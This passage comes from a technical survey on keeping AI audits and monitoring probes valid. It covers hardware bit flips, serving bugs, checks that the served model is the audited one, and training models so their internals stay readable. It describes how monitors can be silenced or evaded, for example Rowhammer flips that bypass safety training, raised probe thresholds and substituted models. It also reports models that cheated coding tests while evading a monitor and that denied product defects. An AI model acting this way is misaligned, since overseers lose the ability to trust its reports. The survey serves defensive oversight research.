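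Even with ten-number faults, the models ended up with practically the same perplexity as fault-free ones, whereas without protection it rose by 4.0 and 5.4. Most of that benefit came from scaling the gradients, which doesn't detect faults. Training calculates gradients in the backward pass to determine how each weight should change. Flipping exponent bit $j$ (counting from 0) multiplies a number by $2^{2^j}$ if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their high exponent bits are 0, and flipping one of these makes the gradient enormous. The system multiplies all gradients by $2^{15}$ during the backward pass, so that more flips shrink a gradient instead, and divides them by the same factor before updating the weights. Scaling alone cut the rise in perplexity to 0.07 and 0.25, so a normal final perplexity is no evidence that the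 detector caught most of the faults.

Both studies used artificial faults, and real ones may be harder to catch. For *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from production for making calculation errors. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, that team tried to detect the errors with checksums on matrix multiplications and mostly failed, which suggests that the defects were in other parts of the chips. In their own experiments, Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults only into matrix multiplications.

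For an auditor, corruption during training is less serious than corruption after validation, because probes and dictionaries fitted to the finished model already account for the faults' effects on its weights. Training faults become a problem when someone assumes that two runs produced the same model. For example, a developer might rerun an approved fine-tune with the same data and code, then reuse the probes and dictionaries from the first run without testing them on the new model.

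### Detecting and repairing damaged weights

A deployed model's weights sit in memory for weeks, and a bit flip there affects every request until someone reloads the weights. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, they read certain memory rows so often that bits change in neighbouring rows. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which flipping 5 to 25 well-chosen bits bypassed a model's safety training.

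LM-Fix runs a fixed test prompt through the model and compares the last layer's output with a stored copy from the undamaged model. Any difference raises an alarm. Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 random single-bit flips into each of ten models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. The check caught 91% to 99.8% of the flips, depending on the model, when the prompt was 200 tokens long, but only 8% to 48% when it was one token long. Rounding can erase a small error before it reaches the last layer, and a longer prompt gives the error more chances to get there. Running the 200-token check after every response added 1% to 7.7% to the running time.

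The bit flips that the check missed were mostly in the least significant bits and didn't noticeably change perplexity. The check also caught every targeted attack in a test on one 3-billion-parameter model, though none of the attackers had tried to evade it. An attacker who knew the test prompt could look for flips that the check would miss.

Requiring an exact match is difficult in practice. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which a chip adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, found that changing only the batch size moved bfloat16 activations by about 1%. An operator therefore has to run the test prompt under exactly the conditions that produced the stored copy, or the check will flag a healthy model. Allowing a 1% difference would avoid these false alarms but miss many small flips.

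LM-Fix can also repair a weight without reloading the model, because each stored output gives an equation for the weights that produced it. Suppose a layer computes $w_1+2w_2$ for the test input, with $w_1=2$ and $w_2=3$, so the stored output is 8. A bit flip changes $w_2$ to 7, and the output becomes 16. After locating the damaged weight, LM-Fix solves $2+2w_2=8$ and recovers $w_2=3$. It can repair up to 50 weights per layer this way, using extra memory equal to 1.9% to 5% of the model's.

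*BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) compares what an operator can do with and without a clean copy of the model. With a clean copy, the method runs the same prompts through both models and finds the first block (a group of layers) where the activations differ by more than ordinary numerical noise. It then narrows the search to the attention or feed-forward part of that block, and finally to individual weights and bits. Restoring the clean weights returned accuracy to normal in every test.

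Without a clean copy, the method can only identify the block. Because each block adds its result $F(h)$ to the residual stream $h$, the operator can turn its influence up or down with a factor $\alpha$:

$$h_{\text{next}} = h+\alpha F(h)$$

Karamat and colleagues scaled the output of one block at a time by a factor $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4 and measured the loss on a set of exam questions. This had little effect on healthy blocks, but when a block was damaged, the loss rose sharply as they amplified its output and fell as they weakened it. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a flip had cut accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 61% to 3.2%. Setting $\alpha$ to 0, which removes the damaged block's contribution, brought accuracy back up to 51%.

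The researchers chose flips that do as much harm as possible, and a model with 3.2% accuracy is obviously damaged even without an audit. It is unknown whether the method would find the mild damage that worries auditors. Silencing a block also changes the activations in every later layer, so an operator who makes this repair should revalidate any probe that reads them.

### Serving bugs that left the weights intact

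A model with undamaged weights can still run incorrectly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains how three overlapping bugs degraded Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

1. A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers with settings for a much longer context window. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in load balancing made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.
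2. A faulty configuration, deployed on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors.
3. A change to the code that selects tokens exposed an older compiler bug, which sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. The bug came and went with the batch size, with the operations that ran before it, and even with whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding it, and Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

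Anthropic does not give the overall share of requests affected by the last two bugs. According to its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), the company had identified the causes of all the reported problems by 12 September, more than five weeks after the first bug appeared.

Anthropic's evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Users reported different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to the faulty conversations. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken implementations, and says it will run quality checks continuously on its production systems.

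An outside auditor could easily have missed the routing error too. With 0.8% of requests affected, an auditor who sent 100 independent requests would have had a 45% chance that none were misrouted. Real test sessions would have been even less informative, because once a request reached the wrong server, follow-up requests tended to go there as well. All 100 questions in a session might have reached healthy servers, or all might have reached faulty ones.

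The postmortem doesn't discuss monitoring tools, but the bugs would probably have affected them differently. The compiler bug acted after the model had computed its probabilities, so a probe reading the user's prompt would have given its usual score. A monitor reading the model's answer or chain of thought would have received text the model wouldn't normally have written. The routing error might have changed the activations, depending on how the two server types' settings differed.

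### Probes and numerical noise

There appears to be no published study that injects hardware faults into a language model and measures the effect on a probe or feature dictionary. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) lists the focus on model outputs as a gap in existing work on bit flips. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) uses explanation scores to identify the weights of image classifiers that most need protection from faults. Flips in those weights did more damage than flips in random or large ones, so the scores contained information about the healthy network. This result does not show whether explanations stay accurate once a network is damaged.

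Khatri's study of ordinary rounding differences is the closest substitute. Khatri trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative and to recognise spam. Khatri then ran the same probes with other batch sizes and number formats.

| Where the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
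| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.18 |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.23 |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.31 |

Probe verdicts on the prompt were very stable. On generated text, most verdicts that changed did so because the model had written something different. Rounding sometimes changes which of two nearly equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. At the 20th token, verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, but in only 0.15% of cases where the tokens matched. When the runs used 32-bit numbers and differed only in batch size, none of 201,960 verdicts changed.

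Investigators who replay an incident should therefore run the logged text through the model rather than regenerate the answer. The table also shows that accuracy is a poor measure of stability. Almost as many verdicts switched from positive to negative as the reverse, so the changes nearly cancelled out.

These results suggest that a random disturbance of about 1% in the activations is harmless to a probe with a clear margin. They are less reassuring about damaged weights, because rounding errors raise some scores and lower others, while a damaged weight can shift every score in the same direction, as in the example where the false-alarm rate rose to 4.2%. Sentiment and spam are also easy tasks, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds to be more sensitive.

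One combination, Gemma-3-4B in the 16-bit format fp16, failed completely because the model produces activations above the format's maximum of 65,504. Most of the recorded activations came out as NaN ("not a number"). In standard floating-point arithmetic, a test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold is always false, so a monitor that received these values would never raise an alarm. In Khatri's runs the model's output was also NaN, which an operator would notice. If only the copy of the activations sent to the probe were faulty, the model would answer normally and the monitor would raise no alarms.

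### Planting a fault to test the audit

An audit may find nothing wrong because the test is broken, just as a monitor may be quiet because it has failed. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) nearly published three such clean verdicts in *The Mask Is Not the Model*.

One test checks that language models do not use information from later tokens when they process earlier ones. It runs two token sequences that differ only in the last token and compares the activations at all earlier positions. In a correct implementation, these are identical at every layer. Three Falcon-H1 models showed a difference of exactly zero everywhere, which looked like a perfect result.

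The team also ran a positive control, a fault planted on purpose to check that the test can find it. They altered the output of one layer so that later tokens leaked into earlier positions, using eight kinds of leak at three depths. The test found all 24 leaks and identified the right layer in each of eight models, but it found none in the Falcon-H1 models. Kim and colleagues then discovered that the Falcon-H1 models, as loaded on their computer, gave identical outputs for different input sequences. The outputs looked plausible and contained no NaNs. The team never established the cause and makes no claim about the models themselves.

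They now accept a clean verdict only if the test has found planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model. Their test had worked perfectly on other models, so a general validation of the method would not have exposed the problem. An operator can apply the same rule to a probe by regularly sending the live system prompts that should trigger the probe. Shire and Kim's canary prompts would serve this purpose. Attackers can also tamper with the instrument itself, for example by raising a probe's threshold.

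A test can pass its positive control and still miss other faults. Kim and colleagues had used sequences of 48 tokens. They later examined some models that process text in chunks, and 48 tokens fit in a single chunk, so sequences of that length can't test the code that passes information between chunks. With longer sequences, they found real leaks starting at token 256 in Zamba2-1.2B and token 128 in Nemotron-H-8B, which are exactly those models' chunk lengths. At 48 tokens, the test would have detected planted leaks of the original kind, and so passed its control, but missed this defect.

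The same few lines of code caused the leak in both models' implementations by adding up the chunks along the wrong axis. Correcting them reduced the leak to exactly zero. The faulty code runs only when certain optional, faster components are missing, which is the case on any ordinary processor and on many research machines. Kim and colleagues could not test the faster version, which a commercial server may well use. An auditor and an operator with identical weights files could therefore be running different computations.

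## Checking that the model in service is the one audited

Suppose an auditor examines a model in March, and in June a company offers customers what it calls the same model. Anyone who wants to rely on the audit needs to answer three questions.

1. Does the company's server hold the weights that the auditor examined?
2. Did the server compute this particular response with those weights?
3. Do the audit's conclusions still hold?

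Outsiders can use cryptography, secure hardware or statistics to check a model's identity, meaning whether its weights and responses are those of the audited model. The validity of the audit's conclusions depends on more than the model. For example, a probe tested only on short prompts may miss attacks in long ones even if the model has not changed.

It is worth checking which model is in service because companies' versions of the same open-weight model can differ widely. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites tests in which Moonshot AI compared companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with a reference version. Some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference in how they used external tools.

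### Hashing the weights

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The auditor publishes the hash of the audited weights file, and the operator later computes the hash of the file in service. If the two hashes match, the file in service is the one that was audited.

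Checking the hash of the weights file takes little compute because the file only has to be read once. It also protects trade secrets, since nobody can recover the weights from the hash. But it assumes that someone trustworthy computed the hash from the weights the server loaded. A dishonest operator could hash the audited file and serve a different one, and a bit that flips in memory after loading leaves the file's hash unchanged.

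A hash of the weight files changes if the model is quantised or if the same weights are saved in another file format, so a mismatch does not show how much the model has changed. A matching hash does not verify the system prompt, the chat template, the sampling settings or the routing of requests.

### Running the audit inside secure hardware

Attestation relies on a signature from a chip instead of the operator's word. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a secure enclave, an isolated computing environment whose memory even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter.

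1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a measurement of the image together with the key.
2. The developer and the auditor check that signature. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends the encrypted test code and questions. Neither can see the other's material.
3. The enclave runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the weights, code and questions to the result. The statement goes into a public log.
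4. When customers use the model, an enclave loads the weights and stops if their hash differs from the one in the log. It signs each response together with the prompt, the hash of the weights and the audit result.

The last step resolves both identity questions. A customer who checks every signature would also notice if a request went to an ordinary server, because the response would lack a valid signature. Since the test questions stay secret, the developer can't train the model on them.

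Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack secure enclaves. The prototype was also expensive. It ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary processors at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 for the 16-bit model on a graphics processor (GPU). That is about 48 times as much, and it was about 110 times slower. (The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the price of ordinary processors without an enclave.)

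Enclaves on GPUs should add much less overhead. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20% on Nvidia's H100, but notes that many data centres use chips that don't support enclaves.

A quantised copy needs to be compared with the original before anyone treats an audit of one as an audit of the other. An enclave can quantise a model and sign a statement that links the hashes of the original and the copy. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could then audit the small copy and deploy the original, but the signature proves only where the copy came from. In their own test, the 4-bit copy answered 51.4% of exam questions correctly and the 16-bit model 58.9%, though some of that gap came from answers the scoring code could not read and from a different context length. Feature dictionaries need even more caution, since simple rounding to 4 bits degrades most of their features.

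### Replaying a response

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) defines inference verification as confirming that a given text came from a specific model running correctly. Running the prompt again and comparing the answers usually fails, because harmless rounding differences can change the text. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no deliberate randomness, and got 80 different answers.

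Their own method, Token-DiFR, avoids this problem by feeding the provider's whole response through a trusted copy of the model. The copy never generates text of its own, so one mismatch cannot derail the rest. At each position, the model gives every candidate token a score, called a logit. Common serving software adds random noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The noise depends only on a starting number, the seed, so a verifier with the same seed can reproduce it exactly. The verifier then measures how far the provider's token $t$ fell short of the best total:

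$$\delta=\max_i\,(\ell_i+T g_i)-(\ell_t+T g_t)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is its noise, and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is. Suppose $T$ is 1, the logits for "cat", "dog" and "fish" are 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0, and the noise is 0.1, 0.7 and 0. The totals are 2.1, 2.2 and −1.0, so the verifier expects "dog". If the provider returned "dog", $\delta$ is 0. If it returned "cat", $\delta$ is 0.1, which a rounding difference could explain. If it returned "fish", $\delta$ is 3.2, which suggests a different model or a fault.

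Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Slightly altered models also matched on most tokens, so the verifier has to average $\delta$ over many of them. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, 300 tokens were enough to tell a 4-bit copy from the original with an AUROC above 0.999. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory of earlier tokens at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

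The verifier collects scores from honest runs on various machines to decide how much difference is harmless. Including more kinds of machine reduces false accusations but makes small changes harder to detect. When the honest runs covered several hardware setups, a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was still hard to detect on the same Qwen model after 10,000 tokens (AUROC 0.77). One honest implementation differed so much from the others on this model that the team excluded it. The limit on harmless difference is therefore partly a choice, and an auditor who relies on a probe should base it on how much the probe's scores change as well as on the text.

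### Activation fingerprints

A provider can also send evidence about the activations. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and verifier multiply each activation by the same random matrix, which shrinks thousands of numbers to a fingerprint of perhaps eight. Random projections roughly preserve distances, so a large gap between two fingerprints indicates a large gap between the activations. This method detected 4-bit copies of the model from just two tokens, and it doesn't need a shared sampling seed.

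Matching fingerprints do not prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could write any text, run the audited model over it and send the resulting fingerprints. This would not save money, since the provider would still have to run the full model, but it would let someone tamper with answers. Replaying the tokens with the seed rules this out.

Both methods require access to the weights. A developer can use them on its own servers, and anyone can use them on an open-weight model, but an ordinary customer of a closed model cannot.

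In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They set the temperature to zero, which removes sampling noise and the need for a seed, and replayed about 500,000 tokens from each company. Groq's version was close to the 16-bit reference, and Silicon Flow's was close to an 8-bit copy, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence.

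A weight hash would miss a difference in the template, because the template is not part of the weights. Such a difference could still affect a monitor, since a probe that reads the last position of one template may behave quite differently under another. The researchers treat a high score as evidence that the setup is different, not that the model is worse. They also warn that a dishonest company could serve the right model only when the temperature is set to zero.

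### How many responses to check

Nobody needs to check every response. If a share $p$ of responses comes from another model, and each check recognises such a response with probability $d$, the chance that $n$ independent random checks catch at least one is

$$1-(1-pd)^n$$

With $p=1\%$ and perfect recognition, 300 checks give $1-0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. As a rule of thumb, 95% confidence takes about $3/(pd)$ checks.

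| Responses from another model | Chance that a check recognises one | Checks needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 |
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 29,956 |

Finding no substituted responses in a sample puts a likely upper limit on how common substitution is, but does not rule it out. If only 0.1% of responses came from another model, error-free checks of 300 random responses would miss all of them 74% of the time.

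The formula also assumes that the checks are independent and resemble the traffic that matters. Requests sent in one session may all reach the same server, as they tended to in Anthropic's routing error. If someone swaps the model for only one customer, checks on other customers' requests will never detect the swap.

### Proofs about secret weights

Commercial developers are unlikely to give their weights to every customer who wants to check a response. IMMACULATE lets a developer prove something about how it used its weights without revealing them.

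1. The developer publishes a hash of the full-precision model.
2. With each response, the server sends a hash of the logits it used. It keeps the logits, or a shorter record of them, for a limited time.
3. The auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, and asks for a proof only after receiving the response. By then the server can no longer change its record.
4. The server reruns the request on the full-precision model, forces it to follow the same tokens, and measures how far the recorded logits are from the full-precision ones.
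5. The auditor receives these distances, with a proof that the server computed them correctly, and flags the response if too many are large.

One of the distances compares the probabilities that two sets of logits imply. If one set gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. In tests against Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps for an honest 16-bit server, 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% for the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

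Single responses give weaker evidence than these totals. Guo and colleagues set thresholds that they estimated would wrongly flag fewer than one in 100,000 genuine responses, extrapolating from a few thousand. The thresholds flagged 42% to 99% of responses from smaller substitute models, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those from 8-bit copies. The researchers therefore propose about 3,000 checks a day, with an alarm if four are flagged. If 10% of responses came from another model and each of those had a 1% chance of being flagged, the alarm would go off on about 35% of days and almost certainly within a month.

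Keeping the records slowed honest servers by 1% or less, but each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as the original response. The prototype produces its proofs inside an Intel secure enclave, so the method avoids the need for enclaves on GPUs but does not work entirely "without trusted hardware", as the paper describes it. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics alone to show that a secret calculation was correct, would remove the enclave too, but they are far slower. One system that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about half an hour for one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model.

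Guo and colleagues also assume that a dishonest server operator cheats to save money and therefore does so on at least 10% of requests. That is reasonable for a company cutting costs, but not for an intruder who wants to change the answers to a few requests about one subject.

### Recomputing one block at a time

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which also keeps the weights secret but checks the calculation piece by piece. A small enclave can therefore check a model too large to fit inside it.

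1. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks, for example of four layers each.
2. For every request, it saves the activations at the boundaries between blocks and sends the client their hashes.
3. The client later chooses a block at random. The enclave loads that block's weights and saved activations, and checks them against the hashes.
4. The enclave recomputes the block's output from its input and compares it with the saved output, allowing for a small rounding error.

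Because each block's output is the next block's input, a false calculation anywhere makes at least one block fail the check. A 32-layer model has eight blocks of four layers. If the provider altered one block on every request, and the client checked one random block on each of 23 requests, it would have a 95% chance of catching the change.

Recording the activations slowed two language models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, by 4% to 15%, and each check took 6 to 27 seconds. But the allowance for rounding creates a weakness, because in 16-bit bfloat16, harmless errors were often as large as the smallest deliberate changes that could flip the model's answer. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit numbers for checking responses. Their timings appear to come from 16-bit runs, so checking at the recommended precision would probably be slower.

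AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning by saving weights and gradients at intervals and repeating randomly chosen parts of the training in the enclave. This gives evidence that a contractor trained the model as agreed, whereas a weight hash only identifies the finished model. The check added 11% to 36% to training time on the two language models. It would not have caught the backdoor examples in the customer-service data, because the contractor would have trained faithfully on the file it received.

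### Tests on outputs alone

Without the provider's cooperation, a customer can check only the text the service returns. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares each response from the service with a set of responses, typically 100, from a trusted copy of the model. The test scores every response by how highly the trusted copy ranks its tokens. If the service runs the same model, its response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sorted list of scores, so if its responses keep falling near one end, the model is probably different.

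The test needs the trusted copy but no seed or activations. It cannot reliably distinguish 8-bit copies from originals, which Token-DiFR can do within a few thousand tokens.

Output tests are also easier to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that mix responses from the right and wrong models, or recognise benchmark questions and use the right model only for those. Karvonen and colleagues defeated another output test, which measures how improbable a response is under the trusted copy. They adjusted the temperature of a quantised model until its average score matched the original's, and the test then did little better than chance.

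*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make outputs more informative by planting a secret signal in them. The auditor assigns each model a secret list of words and trains a small adapter that makes the model use those words more often when it summarizes its reasoning. The auditor then counts the listed words in a summary. If genuine summaries of that length contain an average of 80 listed words, with a standard deviation of 7, a summary with 52 is four standard deviations below that average.

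This method reliably detected substitutes of a different family or size, but it requires the provider's help during setup, and heavy rewriting can damage the signal. It tests only the summary, so a provider could write the summary with the right model and the answer with a cheaper one. It also can't be used when there is no summary, which was often the case in AISI's long cyber-security tasks.

### Why identity does not settle validity

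An audit can stop being valid even though the model is still the one audited, or remain valid after the model has changed. The table shows the results of two identity checks alongside whether an earlier audit of a probe still holds. It assumes that the verifier replays responses with the original weights and the audited chat template.

| Change | Weight hash | Replayed tokens | Earlier audit of the probe |
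|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights saved in another file format | Differs | Match | Still holds |
| Rotation folded into the weights | Differs | Match, apart from rounding | Fails for probes on the residual stream |
| 8-bit copy | Differs | Differ | Rankings usually survive |
| Older chat template | Matches | Differ | Unknown without a new test |
| Customers send much longer prompts | Matches | Match | Can fail badly |
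| Someone raises the alarm threshold | Matches | Match | Detection rate no longer applies |

The rotation is the hardest case to detect from outputs alone, because replaying the text would show nothing suspicious. A fingerprint taken at the probe's layer would reveal the change. An auditor whose conclusions rest on activations therefore needs to check activations or weights as well as text.

Besides the weights, an attestation could cover the chat template, system prompt, probe and threshold by including their hashes in the signed statement. These hashes would reveal the template and threshold changes in the table, but not that longer prompts had made the probe unreliable, because every file would still be the same.

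Secure records have a similar limit. Wang (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditor?*, describes a fraud-detection system that writes each prediction and its explanation to a blockchain so that insiders cannot delete warnings later. Wang acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the prediction server can still produce false predictions, which the blockchain would then store unaltered.

A signature also does not make the original test more informative. In the trial by Schnabl and colleagues, the attested model gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts in one benchmark, or 2.4%. With so few cases, the true rate on similar prompts could plausibly be from about 1% to 4%.

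## Training models so that their internals stay readable

Realigning a probe, retraining a feature dictionary or resetting a threshold repairs the tool without changing the model. These repairs are limited because even a perfect tool can recover only what the model still stores in readable form. Ordinary training optimizes a language model to predict text, so it doesn't favor keeping a fact readable once that fact no longer helps with prediction.

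In one of Dingeto's small story models, that ceiling was low. Dingeto fitted new probes to the activation at a point in the middle of each story and used them to check an explanation's claims about people, places and objects the story had already mentioned. The probes were confident enough to judge only 37% of 1,200 claims, and they flagged 27 of the 733 false claims and no true ones. In another test, having an independent judge pick the most truthful of five explanations each time reduced the share of false claims only from 75% to 69%.

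The alternative is to also reward readability during training. Only someone who trains the model can do this, so developers can use it but outside auditors can't. It may also make the model worse at its main job.

### Extra heads that keep chosen content readable

RECAP (Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors), which Dingeto proposed in July 2026, works in three steps.

1. The developer chooses content that should stay readable, such as which of 64 common words occurred in the last 64 tokens.
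2. The developer attaches linear heads to one layer. Each head, like a probe, predicts one piece of this content from the activation $h$.
3. The model and the heads train together to minimise a joint loss:

$$L_{\text{LM}}(\theta)+w\,L_{\text{heads}}\big(h(\theta),\,y;\,\phi\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $\phi$ is the heads' weights, $y$ is the correct answers, and $w$ sets how much readability counts relative to predicting text. RECAP uses the heads' training errors to update the model as well as the heads, whereas training an ordinary probe changes only the probe. The model therefore learns to keep the chosen content where a linear classifier can find it.

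Dingeto judged success with fresh probes, fitted after training, because the model and the heads might adapt to each other in ways that would not help a separate probe. This check proved necessary when Dingeto raised the number of words to 512. The heads reached a low loss by learning to answer "absent" every time, but fresh probes could not read the words.

A head can achieve a low loss on a rare word without using the activation. If a word occurs in 1% of passages, a head that always gives it a 1% chance has an average loss of 0.056, compared with 0.693 for a head that always gives it a 50% chance. That is more than nine tenths of the possible improvement. Dingeto fixed this by giving more weight to passages that contain the word, with larger weights for rarer words, so that a constant answer no longer produced a low loss. Newly trained probes then detected the 512 words with an AUROC of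 0.97 to 0.99.

On Dingeto's synthetic story and marketplace models, newly trained probes read the chosen facts perfectly in all five runs, and the language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001. The heads learned nothing about facts that appeared only later in the text, which is a check against invented content. Natural-language autoencoders newly trained on these models described the chosen facts correctly almost every time, without private codes.

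The pretrained Pythia-160M gave more mixed results. With 64 words, fresh probes scored 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 on a control model that had the same further training without heads. The loss rose by 0.010 (about 1% higher perplexity), which is indistinguishable from zero. With 512 words, it rose by 0.14 to 0.20 (15% to 22% higher perplexity). Only 44% of the words that a new verbaliser named had appeared in the text, compared with 6% for the control, so an auditor would do better to trust the probe than the written explanation.

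Dingeto also tested the fresh probe on explanations in which an adversary had replaced a true word with a false one, chosen to keep the reconstruction score as high as possible. The probe still separated true words from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95, while the control model's probe was at chance.

However, the model may not use the content it stores. When Dingeto altered the activations that held this content, the model's behaviour barely changed. A RECAP probe can therefore show that an activation records a word, but not that the word influenced the answer.

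### Building named concepts into the computation

A model can instead be designed so that its output has to pass through readable parts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model from the company Guide Labs. Just before the model scores the possible next words, a concept module splits its activation into three vectors:

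$$h = k + u + \varepsilon$$

The vector $k$ combines directions for about 33,000 named concepts, such as "state elections", which the team had labelled in the training data. The vector $u$ combines roughly three times as many concepts that the model learned without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. Because the score of a word $y$ is the product of $h$ with that word's vector $W_y$, it splits exactly:

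$$\ell_y = k\cdot W_y + u\cdot W_y + \varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose a word's score of 5 is the sum of 3 from named concepts, 1.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder. If the concept "medicine" supplies 2 of the 3, deleting it at the last step lowers the score by exactly 2. This guarantee covers only the last step and does not explain how the earlier layers produced "medicine". A sparse autoencoder fitted afterwards does not provide even this guarantee, because the original model never computed with the autoencoder's features.

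The team's main measure also needs care because it counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones. By this measure, the concept module accounted for 88% of the scores after the main stages of training. In the example, the measure would be 90%, although named concepts supply only 60%. A language model that compared the concepts' names with the words they promote rated the match at 3.8 out of 5.

Madsen and colleagues trained models with and without the module across three orders of magnitude of compute, and report a small drop in performance that stays fixed as scale increases. They acknowledge that the trend makes the design look somewhat better than it is. The module makes up about 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% at 8 billion, so it hurts performance most in the smallest models and the larger ones seem to catch up.

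The evidence for the full-sized model comes from a comparison with other developers' models, most of which were trained with considerably more compute. The base version of Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the 57.8% average of six models of similar size. The gap widened after instruction tuning, when Steerling scored 33.6% on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4%, a relative shortfall of 26%. These models differ from Steerling in data and training as well as architecture, so neither gap isolates the effect of the module.

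Forcing everything through concepts reduces accuracy more. The team removed the remainder $\varepsilon$ from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, which raised the module's share to 100% by construction. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, fell from about 36% to 31%, compared with 25% for guessing. Steerling therefore keeps the remainder.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the output

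Bakker and Anwar apply the same idea to written reasoning. Their post-training objective rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the output that follows it. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ chains of thought $z_1,\dots,z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$, and each pair earns

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\left[\log p(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}p(o_i\mid x,z_k)\Big)\right]$$

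where $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. Suppose there are two chains of thought, and a one-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is $\log(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47. If the output were equally likely after both, the reasoning would reveal nothing about which output was coming, and the reward would be 0.

Two additions are meant to prevent side effects. The first caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning texts, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. The second is a penalty that discourages the model from changing which outputs follow from a given text. Without it, the model could earn the reward by giving ordinary phrases a private meaning.

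The first of Bakker and Anwar's three degraded models was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to keep its reasoning short. The objective recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, 42% on a broad exam and 24% on competition mathematics, while keeping 73% to 82% of the reduction in reasoning length. These recoveries fall short of the "most or all" in the paper's abstract, and a simple reward for longer reasoning was competitive with the objective on this model.

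The results were stronger for the other two models. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had learned to cheat on coding tests while evading a monitor. Another copy of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects by training on documents that described such denials and a monitor watching for them. The last column is the rate of misbehaviour multiplied by the share the monitor missed.

| Model | Misbehaviour | Share the monitor caught | Undetected misbehaviour |
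|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, cheating on code | 86% → 27% | 1% → 37% | 85% → 17% |
| GPT-OSS, denying defects | 56% → 25% | 40% → 93% | 34% → 2% |

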